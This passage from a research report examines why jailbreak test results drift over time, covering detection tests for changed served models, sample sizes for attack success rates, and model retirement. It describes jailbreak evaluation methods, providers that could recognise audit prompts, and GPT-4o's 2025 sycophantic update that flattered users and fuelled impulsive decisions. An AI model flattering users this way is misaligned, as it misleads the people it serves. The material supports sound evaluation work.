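The two sides still disagree about the prime number test. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the paper had tested only primes. They also tested composite numbers, found that GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" in March and "composite" in June, and concluded that every model version was guessing. A later version of the paper tested equal numbers of primes and composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%.

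The objection does less damage to the jailbreak result, because the test measured refusal, which is itself a behaviour. But it still limits what the result means. The June snapshot presumably still contained the information it withheld from AIM, and another attack might have extracted it. Safety training may also not explain the whole fall from 78% to 31%. Chen and colleagues found that the June GPT-4 was worse at following instructions in general. When asked not to apologise or mention being an AI in its responses to sensitive questions, it complied 19% of the time, down from 74%. A jailbreak like AIM is a set of instructions, so a model that follows instructions less closely may resist it for that reason alone.

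### Changes behind a fixed identifier

To find a change within a snapshot, a researcher has to query the same identifier at different times. Facchini did this with OpenAI's `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` in September 2025 and September 2026, testing for bias rather than jailbreak resistance. The model read a startup pitch and decided how much to invest, while the founder's name and university varied across 5,400 calls in each round. Founders from elite universities received about €17,000 more than others in the first round and €13,000 more in the second. A preference for French names over White American ones disappeared. Taken together, the differences between rounds were unlikely to be due to chance, although none passed the strictest statistical test alone. A repeat five weeks after the second round found no further detectable change.

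These results suggest that a fixed identifier does not guarantee fixed behaviour over a year, but they do not establish why. A possible explanation is the configuration of OpenAI's infrastructure, which, according to the company's documentation, changes a few times a year and can alter a model's output. Facchini also could not rule out that the model had been replaced, and the records of the first round do not include the model name that the API returned. It is unknown how far a jailbreak score would have moved in the same year.

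*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from ICML 2026, looked directly at safety behaviour. It reviewed the documentation of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts) and found no complete chain of custody at any of them. This agrees with the scorecard by Abraham and Bucknall. The paper also reported four small tests, called probes, on deployed systems.

One probe looked at responses that steer the user towards something safe without refusing. If a provider trained its model to redirect where it used to refuse, a judge that only looks for refusal phrases would report a higher jailbreak success rate even though harmful answers had not increased. Another probe compared DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints, the addresses to which programs send their requests. A third found variation between languages within a single deployment, which shows that some differences have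 nothing to do with updates.

The remaining probe followed a system for 30 days with a deterministic procedure, designed to remove random choice from the answers. If the procedure works perfectly, a different answer to the same request shows that something in the system has changed. In practice, testers may be unable to arrange this. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* reports that one provider rejected a temperature of zero and accepted only 0.6. In another case, the API returned answers 39 times as long as the hard limit stated in its documentation.

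Across the four probes, behaviour varied with the type of response, where the model was running, the language and the date. The researchers did not attribute the variation to any mechanism. They could not match the systems they queried to a specific version the developer had evaluated, so they had no fixed baseline for comparison. The probes are good evidence that the problem exists but give little indication of how common it is.

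### What companies have admitted

Companies sometimes explain a change after users complain. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In an early assessment, OpenAI attributed this to a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It edited the system prompt on April 27 and started returning to the earlier version on April 28.

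Someone who tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT that week could have used the old version, the new one, the new one with an edited prompt, and then the old one again. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It admitted that its release notes had too little detail, and promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations.

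The update shows that a company can change a model's behaviour for very many people without announcing it, and misjudge how noticeable the change will be. OpenAI's tests before the launch had generally looked good, although some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The update was not a jailbreak patch, and OpenAI's account includes no attack success rates for either version.

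In September 2025 Anthropic reported a different kind of unannounced change. Three separate faults in its infrastructure had intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September (InfoQ, 2025). One fault sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of them in the worst hour. Anthropic wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load and that the problems were "due to infrastructure bugs alone" (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*).

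The company could not have announced these changes when they happened, because it did not know about them. Even a rule requiring providers to announce every deliberate change would not have covered them.

A simple calculation shows how much a fault of this size could distort a jailbreak test. If a share r of requests goes to a faulty system where the attack succeeds at rate b, and the rest go to the normal system where it succeeds at rate a, the measured rate will on average be

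(1 − r) × a + r × b.

With r at 16% and a at 40%, the result lies between 33.6% and 49.6%, whatever the fault does to the model's safeguards. Such a fault could hide a modest improvement between two models, or make one appear where there was none, but it could not produce a fall from 40% to 10%. However, the 16% is an average over all customers, and a single team could by chance have had a larger share of its requests misrouted.

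According to Anthropic, the problems in Claude Code in spring 2026 came from three changes to its products, while the API stayed the same. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, which it explained to users in a dialog box. On March 26 it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. On April 16 it added an instruction to give shorter answers. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic had reversed or repaired all three by April 20.

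The company began investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its own use of the product nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. Outside testers have far less information, so anyone who tests jailbreaks in a product such as Claude Code should record its version number, the date and the reasoning setting.

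### Whether to keep patches secret

Providers have a reasonable case for keeping quiet about safety patches. If a company announces that a filter now catches a certain kind of role-play, attackers learn what to avoid and may learn of an attack that still works on other companies' models. Even a vague notice might reveal that a vulnerability existed and prompt them to look for a variant the patch missed. Filters can also change so often that announcing each adjustment would be a burden.

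A notice can give the date, the models affected and the part of the system that changed without describing the defence, so most of the argument against giving notice doesn't apply. Anthropic has done this at least once. Facchini found a notice that the company had redeployed Claude Fable 5 on July 1, 2026, with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. The documents that Facchini examined otherwise lack dates. A researcher who tested Fable 5 before and after July 1 knows to treat the results as coming from two served systems, and has good reason to suspect the filter if an attack stopped working. The same facts give an attacker very little information about what the filter looks for.

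Withholding the date of a safety change also does little to hinder a determined attacker, because someone who uses a jailbreak regularly will notice when it stops working. The missing date is a bigger problem for researchers who test a model twice a year, since they will not know when the change happened.

The timing of notices is a more serious worry. An immediate notice could prompt attackers who aren't constantly testing to start again, and a patch may take a few weeks to reach every product. Delaying the notice would avoid much of this risk. Researchers need to know which system they tested, but rarely on the same day, and a notice published two months late would still let them interpret their results.

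A version number suits frequent small adjustments better than a notice does. The filter platform in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* already keeps each version fixed and separate, so a provider with a similar system could return the filter's version with every answer. The provider could use arbitrary codes and later publish the date each one came into use. Users could tell from a new code that something had changed, which a cautious provider might dislike, but they could not tell what the change was.

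Providers therefore have a strong case for keeping the details of a defence secret, but a weak one for withholding the date it was introduced. With dated notices, researchers would know that an old score belongs to a system without the current filter. However, if the provider no longer runs that system, nobody outside the company can try a new attack on it.

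## Detecting that a served model has changed

When a provider does not date its changes, researchers can look for them by saving a model's answers to a set of prompts, sending the same prompts again later and comparing the two sets of answers. Some answers will differ even if the provider has changed nothing, because language models generate text partly at random. Researchers therefore have to judge whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

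### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score z_i for each token i in its vocabulary and, at temperature T, picks that token with probability

e^(z_i / T) ÷ Σ_j e^(z_j / T).

Lowering the temperature makes a model more likely to pick the highest-scoring token. At temperature zero, the same request should always get the same answer, but in practice it often does not. Providers process requests from many users in batches, and a batch's contents can affect the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives slightly different scores. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites this as a primary reason why the same request can get different answers. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can decide which one is picked, and the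 rest of the answer depends on that choice.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary across graphics processors (GPUs) and batch sizes. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. The hardware may therefore affect whether a model begins a refusal when the probability of doing so is in that middle range.

These effects rule out the simplest check, looking for any difference in output. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 queries to several API services at zero temperature and ran the same open-weight models locally. The services' answers never exactly matched the local ones.

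Whether a model refuses a request can also vary from run to run. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small open models 876 harmful requests without any jailbreak, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Even at zero temperature, it changed for 5% to 12%, although some of those changes came from the judge.

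### Comparing two sets of answers

Let P be the distribution of answers on the first date and Q the distribution on the second. A statistical test assumes that P = Q and reports a change if the two samples would be very unlikely under that assumption. Its false-alarm rate is the chance that it reports a change when there is none, and its power is the chance that it detects a real one. Researchers usually fix the false-alarm rate in advance, often at 5%, and then look for the test with the most power.

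Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built such a test from a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 × E[k(y, z)].

Here y and y′ are answers from P, z and z′ are answers from Q, all to the same prompt, and E means the average. The function k measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same token or character. If P and Q are the same, answers are as similar across the dates as within each date, and the terms cancel.

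Suppose a model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, and k is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. If nothing changes, the MMD is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If the model later answers "no" every time, the MMD is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

With a limited number of answers, the MMD will rarely be exactly zero. To see how large it could be by chance, a researcher can pool the answers to each prompt, then repeatedly shuffle them into two random groups and recalculate the MMD. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give at least the observed value. A p-value below 5% counts as a detected change.

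Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, its median power was 77.4% against models with watermarks or with weights rounded to fewer bits. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Retraining a model to resist a jailbreak may therefore detectably change its answers to harmless prompts.

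In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. Four companies' endpoints passed every test, including those of Together AI, which co-author Liang co-founded. The researchers disclosed this connection and said they had not shared the results with any provider before publication.

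The 11 endpoints differed from a reference, but this does not show that they had changed over time. The same test can check for such a change by comparing samples from one API on different dates, and it requires only the API's answers.

### Ranking answers against known weights

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use the model's weights to get more information from each answer. For each prompt, the researcher requests one answer from the API and generates m answers on a local copy of the model. The local copy then gives every answer a score, based on how far down its list of likely next tokens each token stood. The API's answer to prompt i, with score s_i, gets the rank

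r_i = (number of local answers with a lower score + U_i × number with the same score) ÷ m,

where U_i is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If both models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, so the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. With n prompts and the ranks sorted from lowest to highest, the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are:

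ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i)]².

Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts, sending each to the API once and generating 100 local answers to each. They varied the share of API answers that came from an altered model from none to all and averaged the test's statistical power over that range. Average power was 86% to 90% when the altered model had a hidden system prompt that made it easier to jailbreak, and 39% to 64% when its weights had been rounded to 4 bits. With 8-bit weights, average power was about 5% for two of the three models, no better than the false-alarm rate.

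The actual false-alarm rate can exceed the intended 5%. When the researchers ran unchanged models on a different type of GPU, the rate was 6% to 9% for the rank test and 8% to 14% for the MMD test. At one provider, the MMD test reported a difference every time because the API left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. With the space restored, the rate fell to 21%.

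This test requires access to the model's weights, so it cannot be used on closed models such as Claude and GPT-5. Running an open-weight model as the reference also presents difficulties.

### Watching a single token

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer, usually as logarithms. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" as a prompt and record these values for the first token of the response. They repeat this several times on each date and average the values for each token. If a_i and b_i are the averages for token i on the two dates, and n tokens appear in the lists, the test statistic is

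S = (1/n) × Σ |a_i − b_i|.

Random shuffles again show how large S could be by chance. In experiments with small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example with ten responses per date. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is modest evidence that not every provider frequently changes the weights behind a fixed identifier. The false-alarm rate during this monitoring is unknown because nobody had a list of the real changes, so the researchers set a very strict threshold. They also asked several companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said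 they could not share details.

The main obstacle to detecting changes is limited access. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which raised the cost of one-token checks there.

A later method needs only the model's output text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which two or more first tokens are almost exactly tied at zero temperature. The model alternates between the tied tokens, and a tiny change in its weights breaks the tie. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints.

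If two tokens are equally likely to come first, three new answers will all start with the same one a quarter of the time, even if nothing has changed. A rule that treated every missing token as a change would produce many false alarms. The researchers instead averaged over five prompts, and in the field they required a shift to last at least four days. Over 23 days, they found eight persistent changes on 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger model.

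### Continuous monitoring

A researcher who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every hour will get more than one false alarm a day. The Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe, deals with this by accumulating evidence over time. It sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours and converts each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text. The resulting fingerprint is a set of vectors for each prompt. To compare two fingerprints, the system calculates the energy distance for each prompt,

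2 × E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

and adds up the results. X and X′ are vectors from the earlier fingerprint, and Y and Y′ are from the later one. Like MMD, this compares the differences between dates with the differences within each date. Shuffling gives a p-value for each new fingerprint against the baseline, and the system combines the p-values using e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 if nothing has changed. When the accumulated evidence passes a threshold, the system reports a change and adopts the newest fingerprint as its baseline.

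Leshin and colleagues tested a fingerprinting system by changing a model on their own server. The system detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit rounding at the first fingerprint after each change. It needed 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It reported each change once and gave no false alarms, but the researchers did not estimate its false-alarm rate over long periods.

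| Method | Access needed | API requests per check | Smallest change detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Answers | About 250 | 42 steps of fine-tuning | 5% by design, 8–14% on another GPU |
| Rank test | Answers and the model's weights | 100 | First pass of fine-tuning on 500 examples | 5% by design, 6–9% on another GPU |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | 10 | One step of fine-tuning | Unknown in the field |
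| Tied first tokens | Answers at zero temperature | 15 | One step of fine-tuning | Unknown in the field |
| Stability Monitor | Answers | 800 | Temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 | None in short trials |

The detected changes are not directly comparable because the teams used different models and standards for success. All the methods except the rank test also need a baseline sample, usually about 250 more answers for the MMD test.

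### What a detected change means for jailbreak results

Some detected changes have no obvious connection with safety. In December 2025 the Stability Monitor reported a change at Parasail, a company that hosts models. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. In a separate case, log-probability tracking found what was probably a superficial change in how the system converted tokens to text, since the probabilities stayed the same. Either detection would be a good reason to repeat part of a jailbreak test, but not to discard an earlier score.

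Whether a detection counts as a false alarm also depends on what the test is for. *AgentProv* (2026) points out that a provider's system prompt can make text-based tests wrongly suggest that the provider has substituted another model. That would mislead customers who only want to know whether they are getting the right weights. For a jailbreak researcher, the detection is correct because the system prompt is part of the served system.

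Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, raised the thresholds of several tests so that honest differences in serving, such as temperature, default system prompts and penalties for repeating words, would rarely trigger them. At those thresholds, the MMD and rank tests could no longer detect a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with a different model.

The researchers' own method uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer is. For an answer with tokens t = 1 to L, its score at temperature T is

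z(T) = Σ (surprise_t − expected surprise_t) ÷ √(Σ variance_t).

The method chooses the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch sum as close to zero as possible, then counts the answers that still score above 3. A provider's choice of temperature shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model produces a few that stay surprising at any temperature. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary endpoints, and the method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

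All the exceptions involved the previous release of the same model, so they matter for comparisons of old and new models. In one setting, the method detected the previous release at most 7% of the time, even when that release supplied a quarter of the answers. Successive releases can evidently give such similar ordinary answers that a general-purpose test misses the switch, but their jailbreak resistance may still differ substantially.

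Detectors can also miss important changes. If a provider adds a classifier that blocks only harmful requests, the model will respond to the letter "x" and continue Wikipedia articles exactly as before. Everyday conversations are only slightly better test prompts. If the classifier affects one in a thousand of them, a sample of 250 will contain no affected conversations 78% of the time.

The obvious remedy is to include jailbreak prompts in the test set, which methods such as model equality testing allow. A block message is so unlike a normal answer that a few prompts may be enough to detect it. If responses changed on the jailbreak prompts but not on the harmless ones, that would suggest a new filter rather than new weights. But none of these methods can identify the cause of a change, so the researcher would still need other clues, such as error codes and returned model names. Sending jailbreak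 prompts would also risk restrictions on the researcher's account.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) takes a more direct approach and tests only the behaviour of interest. A scoring function B rates the baseline answer and the current answer to each prompt, for toxicity for example. The test works like a series of bets that the ratings will differ. It starts with one unit of money, and after each prompt it multiplies the total by

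(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) ÷ e^ε,

where b and b′ are the two ratings, φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts how the ratings differ, and ε sets the size of shift to tolerate. If the behaviour has not shifted by more than the tolerance, the total is unlikely to grow much. If it reaches 20, the researcher can report a shift with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, and can check after every prompt without raising that rate. A jailbreak researcher could use a judge's harmfulness rating as B, so that a new hardware supplier would not set off the test unless it affected the harmfulness of the answers.

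All of these methods compare the current system with a reference, which for a closed model means answers collected before the change. A researcher who has no answers from last spring cannot use these methods to find out whether the provider changed the model in the summer. Published jailbreak papers help only if the raw answers were released, because a success rate alone contains too little information for most of the tests. A team that expects to re-test a model should therefore save a few hundred answers to harmless prompts along with its jailbreak results. Collecting those answers costs a dollar or less on many APIs.

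### Providers that recognise tests

The tests also assume that a provider treats test prompts like any other. Cai and colleagues examined how a provider that had secretly replaced an expensive model with a cheaper one could exploit this assumption. It could keep the original running and send it any prompt that looked like part of a test, recognising such prompts by matching their text or by measuring their similarity to known benchmarks. Tests based on known prompts would then give the expected result, while ordinary customers received the cheaper model.

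A provider could also mix the models at random. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version, the power of the MMD test fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. For smaller models, its power against 8-bit rounding was below 20% even without mixing. That is much lower than the 77.4% Gao and colleagues reported, although their figure also covered coarser rounding and watermarks. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a way to calculate in advance how many queries a researcher would need to detect a given share of rerouted requests, and whether a reasonable budget would be enough.

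Other checks that Cai and colleagues tried were no better at detecting rounding. Trained text classifiers could tell original from rounded models only about half the time, as often as guessing would. Asking a model for its name revealed its family at best, and a system prompt could make it give a false name. Log-probabilities gave the strongest signal of the software methods, but they varied with hardware and software, and a provider can stop returning them. The researchers concluded that no software method was reliable against a determined adversary and suggested trusted hardware that can prove which model it is running.

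Providers can recognise some tests more easily than others. A stream of requests containing only the letter "x" is conspicuous, and so is a fixed set of prompts that arrives every few hours. The rank test sends 100 ordinary user prompts once each, and these are much harder to pick out, though Zhu and colleagues had not tried it against a provider that knew the method. Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider that gave special answers to monitoring requests could create inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage its reputation if anyone found out.

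The audit shows that such deception is possible, but not that any major developer has engaged in it. Legitimate safety measures are a more immediate problem for jailbreak research. A provider that sends suspicious requests to another model, as OpenAI does in Codex, treats jailbreak tests differently from ordinary traffic with no intent to deceive. Matching outputs on harmless prompts are therefore weak evidence that the system behind the jailbreak results has stayed the same.

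### How many requests a jailbreak test needs

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by measuring the attack success rate itself on both dates. The difficulty is that small differences take a lot of requests to detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a success rate p measured on n independent requests as √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two rates, the squares of the two standard errors add up. It follows that the number of requests needed on each date is

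n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5% and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. For a fall from 10% to 5%, the bracketed term is 0.09 + 0.0475 = 0.1375 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is about 430.

| True success rates | Requests needed per date |
|---|---|
| 40% and 10% | About 30 |
| 40% and 30% | About 350 |
| 10% and 5% | About 430 |
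| 2% and 1% | About 2,300 |

A hundred requests per date are plenty to detect the fall from 40% to 10% in the earlier example, but they would detect a fall from 10% to 5% only about 27% of the time. *GuidedBench* (2025) found that 200 test cases were enough to compare jailbreak methods, since their success rates typically differed by more than 10 points. Even 200 requests per date would detect a fall from 10% to 5% only about half the time.

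Low rates are realistic for recent models, as the earlier results for Claude show, but standard test sets are too small to compare such rates reliably. Larsen combined two widely used benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and had 876 requests left after removing duplicates, well under half the number needed to distinguish 2% from 1%. A study that finds "no significant change" at such rates may have been too small to detect one.

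Using the same requests on both dates makes a change easier to detect, because requests that succeed on one date tend to succeed on the other. Miller shows that this reduces the squared standard error of the difference by 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × r, where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the scores. With a correlation of 0.5, detecting the fall from 10% to 5% takes about 230 requests instead of 430. To benefit from this, the researcher needs the result of each request from the first date.

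Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce randomness and save requests, because doing so changes what the test measures. A request that succeeds 30% of the time at the normal temperature may never succeed at zero, so the vulnerability would disappear from the results even though the model had not changed.

### Why repeated attempts count for less

A team with too few requests might send each one several times, but 43 requests sent ten times each give less information than 430 different requests. Two attempts at the same request share whatever makes that request easy or hard to jailbreak, so the result of one helps predict the other. In Larsen's experiment, 72% to 82% of the requests got the same label in all 20 settings, and repeating them added almost no information.

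Following Miller, the squared standard error of an average over n requests with K attempts each is

(V + W/K) ÷ n.

V is the variance of the true success rate from one request to another, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same request. More attempts per request reduce only the error that comes from W. Suppose the overall success rate is 10%, so V + W = 0.09. If a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, W is zero and repeats add no information. If every request succeeds 10% of the time, V is zero and a repeat is as informative as a new request. If V and W are equal, the 430 results are about as informative as 78 independent ones.

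A study that ignores the correlation between repeated attempts at the same prompt will report too much certainty. *The Great Pretender* (2026) has five results for each of 1,000 prompts but calculates its confidence intervals as if all 5,000 were independent. At a success rate of 10%, that gives a margin of error of about 0.8 points. If the five results for each prompt were always the same, the correct margin would be 1.9 points. Miller found a similar problem in tests with several questions about the same text, where the correct standard error was up to three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. The remedy is to average the attempts at each prompt, then calculate the standard error from those averages.

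Extra successes from repeated attempts can also be hard to interpret. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated unmodified requests, they could not tell how many of the extra successes revealed a real weakness and how many were incoherent answers that the judge had marked as successful.

Repeats are more useful for the narrower question of whether the system still treats these particular requests as it did before. Variation between requests then no longer matters, because the researcher compares each request only with itself. Ten attempts at each of 43 requests on both dates could provide good evidence that a provider has changed something, but much less evidence about how the model would respond to other harmful requests.

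## Model retirement and the tests it prevents

All the methods for detecting a change require a model that researchers can still query. Once a provider retires a model, researchers can study the answers they saved, but they cannot test the model against attacks invented later.

Companies routinely retire models. Anthropic says it does this to make room for new ones, and admits as a drawback that "researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies". According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down a large group of older models in 2026 to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model.

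### Notice periods and lifetimes

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and the five notices it published in 2026 gave 60 to 62 days. It also names a date for each current model, usually a year after launch, and does not plan to retire the model before then.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months' notice for specialised variants, such as those for coding. Models with "preview" in their names may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI makes an exception to these minimums when "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline".

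This exception could distort comparisons of jailbreak resistance, because a model that proved very easy to jailbreak would be an obvious candidate for early withdrawal. The old models still available would then be the safer ones of their generation, and comparing them with new models would understate progress. This is only a possibility, since OpenAI's list of past shutdowns does not give safety as the reason for any of them.

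Six months' notice is not guaranteed in practice either. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots three months later, on January 14, 2027. Its documentation gives no reason for the shorter notice.

| Model | Released | Shutdown | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March snapshot) | March 14, 2023 | March 26, 2026 | 36 months |
| GPT-4 (June snapshot) | June 13, 2023 | October 23, 2026 | 40 months |
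| GPT-4o (May snapshot) | May 13, 2024 | October 23, 2026 | 29 months |
| GPT-4o (August snapshot) | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-4o (November snapshot) | November 20, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 26 months |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 13 months |
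| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months |

The shutdown dates are for the companies' own APIs. The release dates come from the snapshot names for OpenAI models and from Anthropic's release notes for Claude models.

OpenAI's models now have shorter lifetimes. GPT-4 lasted more than three years, and GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months when it is retired. Lifetimes also seem to have become shorter at Anthropic, which kept Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, for 25 months.

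These lifetimes limit how far back researchers can compare models directly. In early December 2026, the oldest model available on Anthropic's API is Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. OpenAI still offers models from the summer of 2024, but after January 14 its oldest general-purpose text model will be GPT-5.1, from November 2025. From then on, a researcher with ordinary access to the two APIs will be able to compare a new model directly only with models from about the previous 15 months. Anyone who wants to describe a three-year trend will have to combine shorter comparisons, which will probably use different attacks.

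Some researchers lose access to a model before its shutdown date. In January 2024, OpenAI restricted the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 to existing users, so a new team could not test it during its last two years. A company may also remove a model from its chatbot before removing it from its API. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but did not change the API. Researchers could still test new attacks on GPT-4o through the API, but no longer on the system that ChatGPT users had used.

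### A longer life on another host

A model that has left its developer's API may still answer elsewhere. Claude 3 Haiku was available on two other companies' clouds for months after Anthropic retired it, as Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* and AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* record:

| Where | Shutdown date in 2026 | Days after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | April 20 | 0 |
| Google Cloud | August 23 | 125 |
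| AWS, most regions | September 10 | 143 |
| AWS in Mumbai, São Paulo, Seoul, Singapore and Zurich | November 13 | 207 |
| AWS in Canada | November 27 | 221 |

Abraham and Bucknall found a similar case at Cohere, which retired `command-r-03-2024` in September 2025. AWS kept serving it for another eleven months.

A researcher with access to AWS in Canada could have tried an attack from the summer of 2026 on a Claude model from early 2024. Testing the old model on AWS and the new one on Anthropic's API would be a mistake, because any difference in their scores could come from the host. Testing both on AWS avoids most of this problem.

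Only some customers can use a model during the extra months. After announcing the shutdown of Claude 3 Haiku, Google Cloud offered the model only to existing customers. AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets out stricter rules for models added to its Bedrock service since September 7, 2026. Once AWS has scheduled a model's retirement, new customers cannot start using it, and existing customers may lose access if they leave it unused for 15 days. A team that runs its jailbreak tests twice a year could lose access before the second round.

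Another host may offer no extra time. AWS follows OpenAI's retirement schedule for GPT-6.1 Sol, with the same exception for safety.

### Ten GPT snapshots

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Over Time*, ran jailbreaks and other attacks on successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen models, and later extended the study to newer releases. Ten of the models were GPT snapshots:

| Snapshot | Shutdown date |
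|---|---|
| `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613` | September 13, 2024 |
| `gpt-4-1106-preview` | March 26, 2026 |
| `gpt-4-0125-preview` | March 26, 2026 |
| `gpt-3.5-turbo-1106` | September 28, 2026 |
| `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` | October 23, 2026 |
| `gpt-4-0613` | October 23, 2026 |
| `gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09` | October 23, 2026 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | October 23, 2026 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | January 14, 2027 |
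| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | January 14, 2027 |

Only the last two of the ten snapshots are still available. OpenAI shut down seven of the other eight within seven months of 2026. The ten snapshots allowed 45 pairwise comparisons, and now only one is possible. The remaining two are both versions of GPT-4o, released 15 weeks apart, so comparing them would provide little evidence of a trend. Both will be shut down in January.

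OpenAI's documentation gives two shutdown dates for `gpt-4-1106-preview`. One entry lists it among models shut down on March 26, 2026, and another, from a notice of April 22, lists it for October 23. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user pointed out that the model was already unavailable when the April notice appeared. The same user later said that March 26 was the shutdown date for the model itself and October 23 the date for versions that customers had fine-tuned. OpenAI has not confirmed this in the thread, but it fits both entries, since the April notice also covered fine-tuned versions of GPT-4. Testers therefore very probably lost access to the ordinary model on March 26.

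Published shutdown dates can also change. OpenAI once listed a speech model, `gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20`, as shut down in July 2026, and later gave its shutdown date as January 6, 2027. The surest way to find out whether a model is still available is to send it a request. OpenAI's API also returns a list of models, with a shutdown date for those that have one.

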